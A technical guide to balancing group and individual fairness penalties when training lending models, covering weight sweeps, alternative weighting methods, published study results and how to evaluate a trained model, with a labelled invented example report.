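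By this measure, fairness added little error on COMPAS and Sentencing, but on Communities and Crime and on Law School the added error grew steadily as the fairness requirement tightened. On Default, it grew substantially with the group and hybrid penalties and was much more stable with the individual penalty. The choice between separate models and a single model made more difference by this measure than in the raw comparison. Using a single model considerably increased the error added by group fairness on Law School, and considerably reduced the error added by individual fairness on Adult.

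A small loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the model is fair. If individual disparity starts out very high, a model might halve it with little loss of accuracy and still treat similar people very differently. Berk and colleagues found few patterns that held across all six datasets, so a lender can't assume that a weight, or an expected loss of accuracy, from someone else's data will apply to its own.

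### Sweeping both weights

Varying one weight at a time misses the interaction between the penalties. In the earlier example with four applicants, the individual penalty cost nothing on its own and reduced accuracy only once the group penalty had pushed equally qualified people apart. To find such effects, an engineer has to vary both weights together:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets. Settle the similarity measure and the definition of the group gap before training anything.
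2. Train the model without penalties from several random starting points, or seeds. Record the average penalties and how much they vary between seeds.
3. Pick a range of values for each normalised weight, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Five values for each weight make 25 pairs.
4. Train a model for each pair with at least five seeds, which makes 125 runs. Measure accuracy, the group gap and individual disparity on the validation set, and average over the seeds.
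5. Discard any pair of weights if another pair does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. Keep it if the difference is no larger than the variation between seeds.
6. Add finer steps around the most promising pairs. If one of them uses the highest weight in the grid, extend the grid.
7. Choose a pair on the validation set, then measure the chosen model once on the test set.

The values tried for each weight need to be widely spaced because an engineer rarely knows the right order of magnitude. Liu and colleagues searched weights from 0.000001 to 150 for their group penalty. Including zero among the values for each weight gives results for each penalty alone, so the engineer can see what adding the second penalty changes.

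The table shows invented validation results for six pairs of weights. Individual disparity is relative to the unpenalised model.

| wG | wI | Error rate (%) | Group gap (points) | Individual disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 21.0 | 8 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 20.5 | 19 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.5 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 24.5 | 6 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 10 | 24.0 | 5 | 0.50 |

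The fifth model can be discarded because the sixth is better on every measure. The other five are on the frontier. Many lenders would prefer the fourth, which halves the group gap and cuts individual disparity by a third but lowers accuracy by 1.5 points.

If the engineer plotted the measures two at a time, they would rule that model out, because the second model beats it on error and group gap, the third on error and individual disparity, and the sixth on the two fairness measures. No single model beats it on all three measures, so the engineer has to compare all three at once.

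### A sweep with two adversaries

In *Adversarial Learning of Group and Individual Fair Representations*, Liu and Wong swept both weights using a method called GIFair. An encoder turns each person's features into a new representation, and a classifier makes predictions from it. Two adversaries are trained to detect unfairness in the representation. One learns to give the two groups different average outputs, and the other learns to give different outputs to people who were near neighbours in the original features. The encoder is trained to make both adversaries fail while keeping the classifier accurate. The loss is the classifier's loss plus one weighted term for each adversary.

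Liu and Wong kept the weight on the classifier's loss at 1, varied the other two weights from 0.1 to 20, and trained each combination with five seeds. They then plotted the measures in pairs. On the German credit data, at an accuracy of about 76%, GIFair had a parity gap of about 2 points, compared with at least 3 points for the earlier methods.

This difference is small for a test set of this size. The German test set has 300 people, about 81 of them in the smaller group, so changing the decision for one person in that group moves its approval rate by 1.2 points. Liu and Wong also drew their frontiers from average results on the test data. Choosing the best of many settings on the same data used to evaluate them makes the chosen setting look better than it is, so the steps above use a separate validation set.

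They also switched off each penalty in turn on COMPAS. Without the group penalty, the model predicted that 47% of African-American defendants and 29% of others would reoffend, compared with 40% and 38% when every weight was 1. Without the individual penalty, 14 pairs of nearly identical defendants got different predictions, compared with one pair when every weight was 1. The two defendants in each pair differed by a single day in the time between arrest and screening.

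In this case, equal weights largely solved both problems. But Liu and Wong don't report the number of mismatched pairs when the model is trained without the group penalty, or the group gap when it is trained without the individual penalty. Those two figures would show how much each penalty interferes with the other.

### Good compromises that weights miss

Even a very fine grid of weights can skip a good model. Suppose three models are equally accurate. The first has a group disparity of 0 and an individual disparity of 10, the second has 10 and 0, and the third has 6 and 6. With weights a and b, their penalties add up to

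10b, 10a and 6a + 6b.

Training would select the third model only if 6a + 6b were less than both 10a and 10b, and therefore less than their average, 5a + 5b. This is impossible for positive weights. With both weights set to 1, the totals are 10, 10 and 12, and with unequal weights one of the two extreme models has the lowest total. But a lender that can't accept a disparity above 7 would want only the third model.

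The problem doesn't arise if every term in the loss is convex in the model's parameters and at least one is strictly convex. A convex function has no separate valleys, so a downhill path always leads to the lowest value. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) cites a result that, under these conditions, weighted sums can reach every efficient compromise or come as close to it as the engineer likes. Most neural networks have non-convex losses, but Berk and colleagues' regressions are convex, which is why varying a weight could trace their frontiers.

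Replacing one of the penalties with a hard constraint avoids this problem. Capping the group gap, for example, leaves only λI to sweep. Lowering the cap in steps then produces a frontier, including compromises that no choice of weights would produce.

A simple way to approximate a cap is to penalise only the excess over it. In the three-model example, with a cap of 7 on each measure, the penalty could be the squared excess on group disparity plus the squared excess on individual disparity. The first two models each exceed one cap by 3, so each gets a penalty of 9. The third exceeds neither cap, so its penalty is zero and training selects it.

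Another common method raises λG while the gap is above the cap and lowers it when the gap is below the cap. This can fail on a non-convex problem. In the example, the method could alternate between the first two models without settling on the third.

If the lender can run two models at once, averaging their scores may work even better. For both the squared gap in average scores and the Laplacian penalty, the averaged scores never have a higher penalty than the average of the two models' penalties. Averaging the first two models would therefore give penalties of at most 5 and 5, which is better than the third model. This guarantee doesn't extend to decisions made with a hard cutoff, where the averaged model can have a wider approval gap than either original.

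Choosing a cap involves a value judgement too. It means counting any reduction below the limit as worthless and any excess as unacceptable, so a lender with a two-point cap would give up no accuracy to narrow the gap from two points to one. A model that just meets the cap on the training data will often exceed it on new applicants, so the engineer should aim somewhat lower and check the gap on the validation set.

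### Gradient normalisation

Some methods adjust the weights automatically during training. GraphGini, for example, uses gradient normalisation, which is designed to make all the loss terms improve at a similar rate.

GraphGini first trains a network on the prediction loss alone. From then on, it tracks each loss term's value as a fraction of its starting value, and the size of the term's gradient, which measures how strongly the term is currently changing the model's parameters. It raises the weights of terms that have fallen less than average and lowers the others.

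Suppose the prediction loss has fallen to 90% of its starting value, the group term to 60% and the individual term to 30%. The average is 60%, so the method aims to make their gradients 1.5, 1 and 0.5 times the average gradient size. Sirohi and colleagues' printed formula multiplies each gradient by its weight twice, so an engineer should check the code before copying the formula.

They tested the effect on Credit with a graph convolutional network.

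| | AUC | Individual disparity (thousands) | Individual-fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.68 ± 0.00 | 1.82 ± 0.13 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Gradient normalisation | 0.68 ± 0.00 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |

Individual disparity fell by 88% with no loss of AUC. The ratio's spread of 0.20 is the impossible figure mentioned earlier. It's unclear what the fixed weights were, because Sirohi and colleagues state in one place that all of them were 1 and in another that the individual penalty's weight was 0.000005. The second is more plausible, because at a weight of 1 a disparity of 1,820 would add 1,820 to the loss, far more than the prediction loss.

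In either case, they compared automatic weighting with only one fixed setting on one dataset. If the fixed weight was 0.000005, the final individual penalty added only about 0.01 to the loss, so they could probably have raised the weight. A sweep might have found a larger fixed weight that worked as well as automatic weighting.

Gradient normalisation treats proportional progress on each term as equally valuable, so a 10% fall in the prediction loss counts the same as a 10% fall in individual disparity, whatever either means for applicants. It also weights the terms differently on different datasets. On Credit, the group term's weight started below that of the prediction loss and later overtook it, while on Income and Pokec-n the prediction loss kept the largest weight throughout. A bank using the method would not have decided on the change seen on Credit, and an auditor would have trouble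 finding a reason for it.

### Focal loss

Liu and Wong noticed that GIFair's individual term was much smaller than the other two and so had less influence on training. To balance them, they multiplied each loss L by (1 − L)^γ, which gives small losses larger weights. The idea comes from focal loss, which gives more weight to the examples a classifier predicts poorly.

With γ = 2 and losses of 0.5 for prediction, 0.2 for the group term and 0.05 for the individual term, the multipliers are 0.25, 0.64 and 0.90. The weighted losses are 0.125, 0.128 and 0.045, so the largest is now about three times the smallest instead of ten times.

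There is a trap in this formula. If the program treats the multiplier as part of the function it minimises, the slope of each term is

(1 − L)^(γ−1) × [1 − (1 + γ) × L].

The slope is negative when L is above 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 2, gradient descent would therefore increase any loss between one-third and 1, including the prediction loss of 0.5 in the example. An engineer can avoid this by holding the multipliers constant within each training step.

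The formula also gives a disparity less weight as it grows. With γ = 2, a group loss of 0.1 has a multiplier of 0.81, and a group loss of 0.6 has a multiplier of 0.16. Most lenders would want a fairness penalty to do the opposite. On the German data, the focal version raised the best agreement between neighbours' predictions from about 0.786 to 0.794. Liu and Wong explain that it gave individual fairness more weight and group fairness less, so the method shifted the compromise toward individual fairness.

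### Choosing weights for groups instead of penalties

Tanji and colleagues object to fairness penalties because they can produce a model that predicts worse than necessary for everyone. They trained logistic regressions with an individual-fairness penalty on three samples of US employment data, varying the penalty's weight over a wide range. In all three samples, other models had a lower prediction loss for one gender without a higher loss for the other.

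BADR trains the model on a weighted sum of each group's prediction loss, with weights that add up to 1 and no added penalty. An outer optimisation searches for the group weights whose trained model scores best on a chosen fairness measure. This is called bilevel optimisation because one problem sits inside another. To save time, BADR alternates small updates to the model and to the weights instead of retraining the model for each set of weights. It also estimates how the model would respond if the weights changed.

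A model with one parameter, w, illustrates the method's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose group A's prediction loss is (w − 1)², group B's is (w − 3)², and individual disparity is w². Minimizing a weighted sum of the two group losses gives a value of w between 1 and 3.

| | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Individual disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

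BADR would select w = 1, the fairest model in its range. A strong enough individual penalty could lead to w = 0.5, which predicts worse for both groups than w = 1 but has a quarter of the disparity. Tanji and colleagues would reject this model as inefficient, but a lender whose main aim is consistent treatment might accept it.

BADR therefore assumes that fairness never justifies raising the prediction loss for every group. It also treats accurate prediction as good for a group, which is doubtful if past outcomes are biased or if an accurate prediction means a refusal. Its efficiency guarantee requires a strong form of convexity that neural networks don't generally satisfy. The outer problem optimises a single measure, so a lender who cares about both the group gap and individual disparity would still need weights to combine them.

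### Weights that change over time

A lender's priorities may also change while the system is in use. In *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*, Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025) assume that the right balance between fairness measures is unknown in advance and may shift. Their example is a platform that sells advertising slots to political parties. In each round, the platform picks a party, earns revenue and incurs a penalty for each party whose share of the slots differs from its target.

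The system learns by raising a party's weight after a good result, which makes that party more likely to be picked again. A graph specifies which choices also reveal the results other choices would have produced. In simulations with five parties and 30 to 80 rounds, systems that used the graph came closer to the best possible result than one that learned only from its own choices.

These changing weights apply to the platform's choices. The fairness penalties are added together, each with a fixed weight of 1, so the balance between fairness and revenue depends on how Zhou and colleagues scaled the numbers. They rescaled each party's revenue to a range of 0 to 1. A share 10 percentage points off target therefore counts as much as a tenth of that range, and a party that pays ten times as much per slot has no advantage.

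They did not test the method on group and individual fairness together. Lending would be a harder case because a lender waits months or years to learn whether someone repays. Changing the weights over time would also create a new individual disparity, since two applicants with identical finances could get different decisions because one applied in March and the other in June.

### When a higher weight does little

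Sometimes changing a weight has almost no effect. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* illustrates one reason with two loan applicants from different groups. If both are more likely than not to repay, the most accurate decision is to approve both. This already gives the groups equal approval rates, so no weight on a parity penalty changes the decision. The weight matters when one applicant's chance of repaying is above 50% and the other's is below.

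The study then trained linear models on two real datasets, 30 times each, with four group penalties. It weighted the prediction loss by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, so a λ of 0.3 corresponds to a λG of about 0.43 here.

On German lending data, 72.8% of people aged 25 or over and 57.8% of younger people had the favourable outcome, both above 50%, and the choice of λ had little effect on any of the group gaps. On heart disease data, the rates for the two sexes were 75% and 44.9%. Accuracy tended to fall once λ passed 0.3, while the gaps in positive predictions and false positive rates narrowed. The gap in false negative rates didn't change significantly. The equal-opportunity gap grew, possibly because it was initially so small that the calculations became unstable.

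Comparing group averages this way is only a rough check. The two-person calculation predicts that decisions for the heart disease data should change at a λ of about 0.05, well below the point where accuracy began to fall. Real groups contain people on both sides of the cutoff, and a penalty can change decisions for people near it even when both group averages are above 50%.

### When a higher weight makes things worse

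When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 on the Adult dataset, the parity gap narrowed from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising the weight further to 0.1 widened the gap again.

This can't happen to the penalty itself if training finds the true minimum. Let G be the group penalty and L everything else in the loss, including the individual term with its weight fixed. Model 1 minimises L + λ₁G, and model 2 minimises L + λ₂G, where λ₂ is larger. Each model is at least as good as the other on its own objective, so

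L₁ + λ₁G₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁G₂ and L₂ + λ₂G₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂G₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling L₁ and L₂ gives (λ₂ − λ₁) × (G₂ − G₁) ≤ 0, so G₂ can't be larger than G₁. The individual penalty, however, can rise or fall as λG increases.

An engineer who sees the group gap widen at a higher λG should therefore first check the group penalty on the training data. If the penalty rose, the optimiser failed to find the minimum, and a smaller step size or longer training may help. If it fell on the training data but rose on the validation data, the model is overfitting. If it fell on both, the penalty and the gap measure different things. In Liu and colleagues' work, training reduced a distance between score distributions, but the reported gap was a separate measure.

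Their experiment also shows that settings other than the fairness weights can change the group gap. One is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, which engineers use to prevent overfitting. Raising it from 0.001 to 10 narrowed the parity gap from 7.2 to 4.2 points. Engineers who retune this setting for each pair of fairness weights, as Berk and colleagues did, should report its value alongside λG and λI, because it may account for part of the change in the group gap.

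## Judging the trained model

An evaluator should ask the lender for the following results, all measured on applicants the model did not see in training:

- accuracy, overall and in each group, next to the accuracy of giving everyone the more common decision
- the group gap, with each group's approval rate
- individual disparity, overall and in each group, with the similarity measure behind it
- a version of individual disparity that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs
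- the same figures with no penalties, with each penalty alone and with both
- the spread of each figure over several seeds

Some failures leave the main fairness figures looking good. For each of these, one extra number exposes the problem.

| Failure | What looks good | Number that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone gets the same score | Group gap and individual disparity are near zero | Share of applicants approved |
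| The outputs shrink | The Laplacian penalty falls | The penalty divided by the variance of the outputs |
| The better-treated group becomes worse off | The individual-fairness ratio is near 1 | That group's own disparity, with and without penalties |
| Errors cancel inside a group | The group gap is near zero | AUC within each group |
| Fairness holds only on the training data | The group gap in training is small | The group gap on new applicants |

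### Near-constant scores

When Goethals and colleagues tested Zemel and colleagues' method on the Adult dataset, only 0.5% of people got a favourable prediction. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was half a percentage point, down from 26 points without the method. Accuracy fell by four points to 76.6%, which is barely better than predicting a low income for everyone, since 76.1% of the people in the data have low incomes. Within each sex, the AUC was about 0.50, meaning the model ranked people no better than chance.

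On the same data, a method that changes the least certain decisions made favourable predictions for 39.3% of people. Goethals and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to compare the accuracy of models that select different shares of people, because in practice a budget or quota often limits how many an organisation can select. An evaluator can reset the cutoffs so that every model approves the same share of applicants.

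### Shrunken outputs

An evaluator can avoid the effect of scale by dividing the Laplacian penalty by the variance of the outputs or by comparing rankings. Another reason to use rankings, given in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, is that a fixed distance can't be calibrated across individuals. The same distance may include hundreds of people for a typical applicant but nobody for an applicant with an unusual work history.

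*Analyzing the Effect of Sampling in GNNs on Individual Fairness* (2022) sets out the usual ranking measure, NDCG. For each applicant, the evaluator lists the other people by how close their outputs are to the applicant's, then adds up

(2^similarity − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

over the top of the list. Dividing by the same sum for a list in order of true similarity gives a score of at most 1.

Suppose three people have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to an applicant. The correct order gives a sum of 1.26. If the model's outputs swap the first two, the sum is 1.05 and the score is 0.83. But NDCG ignores the size of the differences between outputs, so a model can score 1 while giving two nearly identical applicants very different outputs, as long as everyone else's outputs are further away.

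### Equality through worse treatment

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, discusses levelling down, or reducing a disparity by making the advantaged group worse off without making the disadvantaged group better off. Levelling down can bring an individual-fairness ratio to 1, so the evaluator needs each group's disparity before and after.

Levelling down can affect accuracy too. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared an unpenalised model with four fairness methods on US census survey data. One method set separate cutoffs to equalise error rates across groups defined by race and sex. It narrowed the gap in error rates by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-off group. Part of this loss occurred because the method chose cutoffs to maximise balanced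 accuracy, which fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-off group.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, test for harm by comparing each group's accuracy with its accuracy under an unpenalised model. The best outcome is a gain for both groups, and the second best is a gain for the disadvantaged group with a loss for the other. They left out individual fairness because similarity between images is hard to define, but a lender could apply the same test to each group's individual disparity.

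They also found that many fairness methods did not reliably beat an unpenalised model with a well-chosen optimiser and learning rate. A lender that tunes only its penalised models will therefore tend to overstate what the penalties achieve.

With tabular data, closing a gap more often moves benefits from one group to another. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 prediction tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. An evaluator who sees only the gap can't tell whether benefits moved between groups or everyone lost.

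The total number of favourable decisions also matters. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system Meta introduced under a legal settlement. The system improved the measures Meta had to report but raised advertisers' costs, so ads for opportunities reached fewer people.

### What group averages hide

If a lender closes the approval gap by approving people in group B who will default ahead of others in B who would repay, the AUC within B falls. Using this AUC as a check assumes that the repayment records are a fair guide to who deserves a loan.

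In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues tested their four language models on jobs and music artists as well as films to see how much inequality group averages can hide. They prompted each model with and without users' personal attributes, producing eight sets of recommendations for each dataset. They used each user's later choices to score that user's top ten recommendations from 0 to 1. They applied the same inequality measures to individual scores and to group averages, whereas earlier studies had used different measures for the two.

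The table shows results for GLM-4-9B, generally the most accurate model, when the prompt contains no personal attributes. The groups combine three attributes, such as gender, age and occupation.

| Recommendations | Users | Groups | Users with at least one hit | Gini index between groups | Gini index between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 37.7% | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 5.4% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
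| Music artists | 16,611 | 29 | 65.8% | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Rampisela and colleagues also grouped users by one or two attributes at a time. Inequality between groups generally grew with the number of groups, while inequality within groups mostly stayed about the same. For every grouping, inequality was higher within groups than between them, and nearly as high as among all individuals.

This is partly arithmetic, because averages over many people vary less than individual scores. The hit rates explain much of the rest. On the film data, 62.3% of users got no hit and scored zero, so the individual Gini index must be at least 0.62. The index also compares all users, whether or not they are similar, so a high value doesn't show that the models treated similar people differently.

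The choice of measure could reverse the ranking of the models. On the film data, Llama-3.1 without personal attributes was the fairest to individuals by standard deviation and the least fair by the Gini index. It also made the worst recommendations. Low scores have little room to vary, so its standard deviation was small, as also happens with shrunken outputs. The Gini index corrects for the average.

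The language models were small, but two conventional recommendation systems gave similar results. Rampisela and colleagues suggest putting both between-group and within-group terms in the training loss, but they only audited finished recommendations and did not train any model this way.

### New applicants

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) warned that neural networks can look fair in training but not on test data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, later measured this effect on COMPAS and Adult. On COMPAS, the group gap was larger on new data than in training, especially with little training data. Some penalties made the difference between these two gaps twice as large as in an unpenalised model.

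Laakom and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on the difference in average predictions between men and women. Among new COMPAS defendants, the gap was 5.6 points with 250 training examples and 2.6 points with 2,500. Putting equal numbers of men and women in each training batch cut these gaps to 4.2 and 0.3 points.

The test data should also resemble the lender's real applicants. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluated eight fairness methods on artificially balanced test sets and on random samples. On average, the parity gap was 138.4% larger on the random samples, and the equal-opportunity gap was 49.7% larger.

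### Differences between seeds

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of training the same small network 50 times on US census data. The gap in error rates between men and women varied widely across runs, while overall performance barely changed. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples. The gap also varied between passes through the data within a single run, so an engineer can use one run to estimate the spread across runs when repeating the training is impractical.

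*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses the spread across seeds to set a threshold for comparing models. If a measure has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. About 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, so only a larger difference is good evidence that one model is fairer. Averaging over n seeds for each model lowers the threshold to 2.77σ/√n. With a σ of 1.5 points, two single runs must differ by 4.2 points, but two averages over five seeds need to differ by only 1.9. The estimate of σ is also rough, and *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* treats its own, from six runs, as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

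The random seed can change which method an audit recommends. When Tomar repeated audits with a different seed, which also changed the sample of people, the recommended method changed in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed it in only 37.3%. A lender's results from a single run may therefore look good only by chance.

### Why published results are hard to compare

"Group fairness" can mean equal approval rates, equal error rates or equal individual disparity, and "individual fairness" can mean a low Laplacian penalty, matching rankings or equal benefits for everyone. When Dong and colleagues compared three graph methods on three measures of individual fairness, each method did best on the measure it was designed for. The 2022 survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* found that 45% of publications used only one fairness measure. Even two studies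 that use the Laplacian penalty can't be compared directly if one bases similarity on people's features and the other on the links between them.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched Web of Science, the IEEE's library and a preprint archive for work on both kinds of fairness. Their query combined terms such as "individual fairness" or "consistency" with terms such as "group fairness" or "equalized odds". They removed the many papers that mentioned both ideas only as background and didn't formalise a trade-off between them, which left 16 works. The list includes GEIF but not GUIDE, FairGI or GraphGini, so it covers only part of the field.

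Of the 16 works, 13 use at least one of three old datasets. Adult and the German credit data each appear in nine works and COMPAS in eight, while no other dataset appears in more than two. The review's text puts each at about 20% of the studies, but that figure matches each dataset's share of all dataset mentions in the review's table. The data can also differ between papers that use the same dataset, as with COMPAS, which has 5,278 people in Goethals and colleagues' version and 6,167 in Chen and colleagues'.

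The review's table doesn't list the computation needed for five of the 16 works, and only one work systematically analyses how computation relates to fairness and accuracy. Xu and Strohmer's adjustment took less than two minutes on crime data but more than an hour on law student data. For GIFair, the table gives 30 to 45 minutes on Adult and 45 to 60 minutes on COMPAS, although COMPAS is much smaller. If 30 to 45 minutes is the time for one training run, a sweep of 125 runs on Adult would take 63 to 94 hours. Only nine of the 16 works have public code, which makes it hard to rerun the others on a common dataset.

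### An example report

All the figures in this report are invented. A lender tests its model on 6,000 new applicants from group A and 4,000 from group B, of whom 70% repay. It compares three weight settings with a model with no penalties, using five seeds for each. Individual disparity and score variance are relative to the model with no penalties, and ± shows the standard deviation across seeds.

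| | No penalties | Group penalty only | Individual penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wG, wI | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Accuracy (%) | 79.0 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 0.3 | 77.4 ± 0.4 |
| Accuracy in A, B (%) | 80.0, 77.5 | 79.2, 75.7 | 79.6, 77.1 | 78.0, 76.5 |
| AUC in A, B | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.73 | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.78 |
| Approved in A, B (%) | 73, 53 | 67, 60 | 73, 54 | 68, 60 |
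| Group gap, new applicants (points) | 20 ± 1.0 | 7 ± 1.5 | 19 ± 1.0 | 8 ± 1.5 |
| Group gap, training data (points) | 20 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| Individual disparity | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Individual disparity in A, B | 0.80, 1.30 | 1.20, 1.70 | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Variance of scores | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Disparity divided by variance | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

An evaluator might start with the approval rates. Every model approves about 65% of applicants and is clearly more accurate than approving everyone, which would be right 70% of the time. So none of them makes nearly the same decision for everyone.

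The group penalty alone cuts the gap from 20 points to 7, but it raises individual disparity by 40%. The gap was only 3 points on the training data, so the lender shouldn't quote the training figure. The AUC in B also falls from 0.79 to 0.73, which suggests that the model closes part of the gap by approving the wrong people in B.

The individual penalty alone reduces individual disparity by 20% after correcting for the halved variance of the scores. Without that correction, the reduction appears to be 60%. The gap is 19 points, which is within seed noise of the original 20.

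With both penalties, the gap is 8 points, compared with 7 with the group penalty alone. This difference and the extra loss of accuracy are also within seed noise. Adding the individual penalty brings the AUC in B back up to 0.78 and cuts individual disparity from 1.40 to 0.50, or from 1.47 to 0.83 after correcting for variance. The model with both penalties is clearly the better of the two with a narrow gap.

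The individual-fairness ratio of exactly 1 should be read with care. Each group's disparity divided by the variance is now 0.83, but without penalties it was 0.80 for A and 1.30 for B, so B has gained a lot and A has gained nothing. Accuracy has fallen in both groups, so the model fails Tan and colleagues' no-harm test, although B's approval rate has risen by seven points.

The lender could fairly say that the model cuts the approval gap by more than half and treats similar applicants in B more consistently, but is 1.6 points less accurate. It shouldn't say that the model halves unequal treatment of similar people, because most of that reduction comes from compressed scores.
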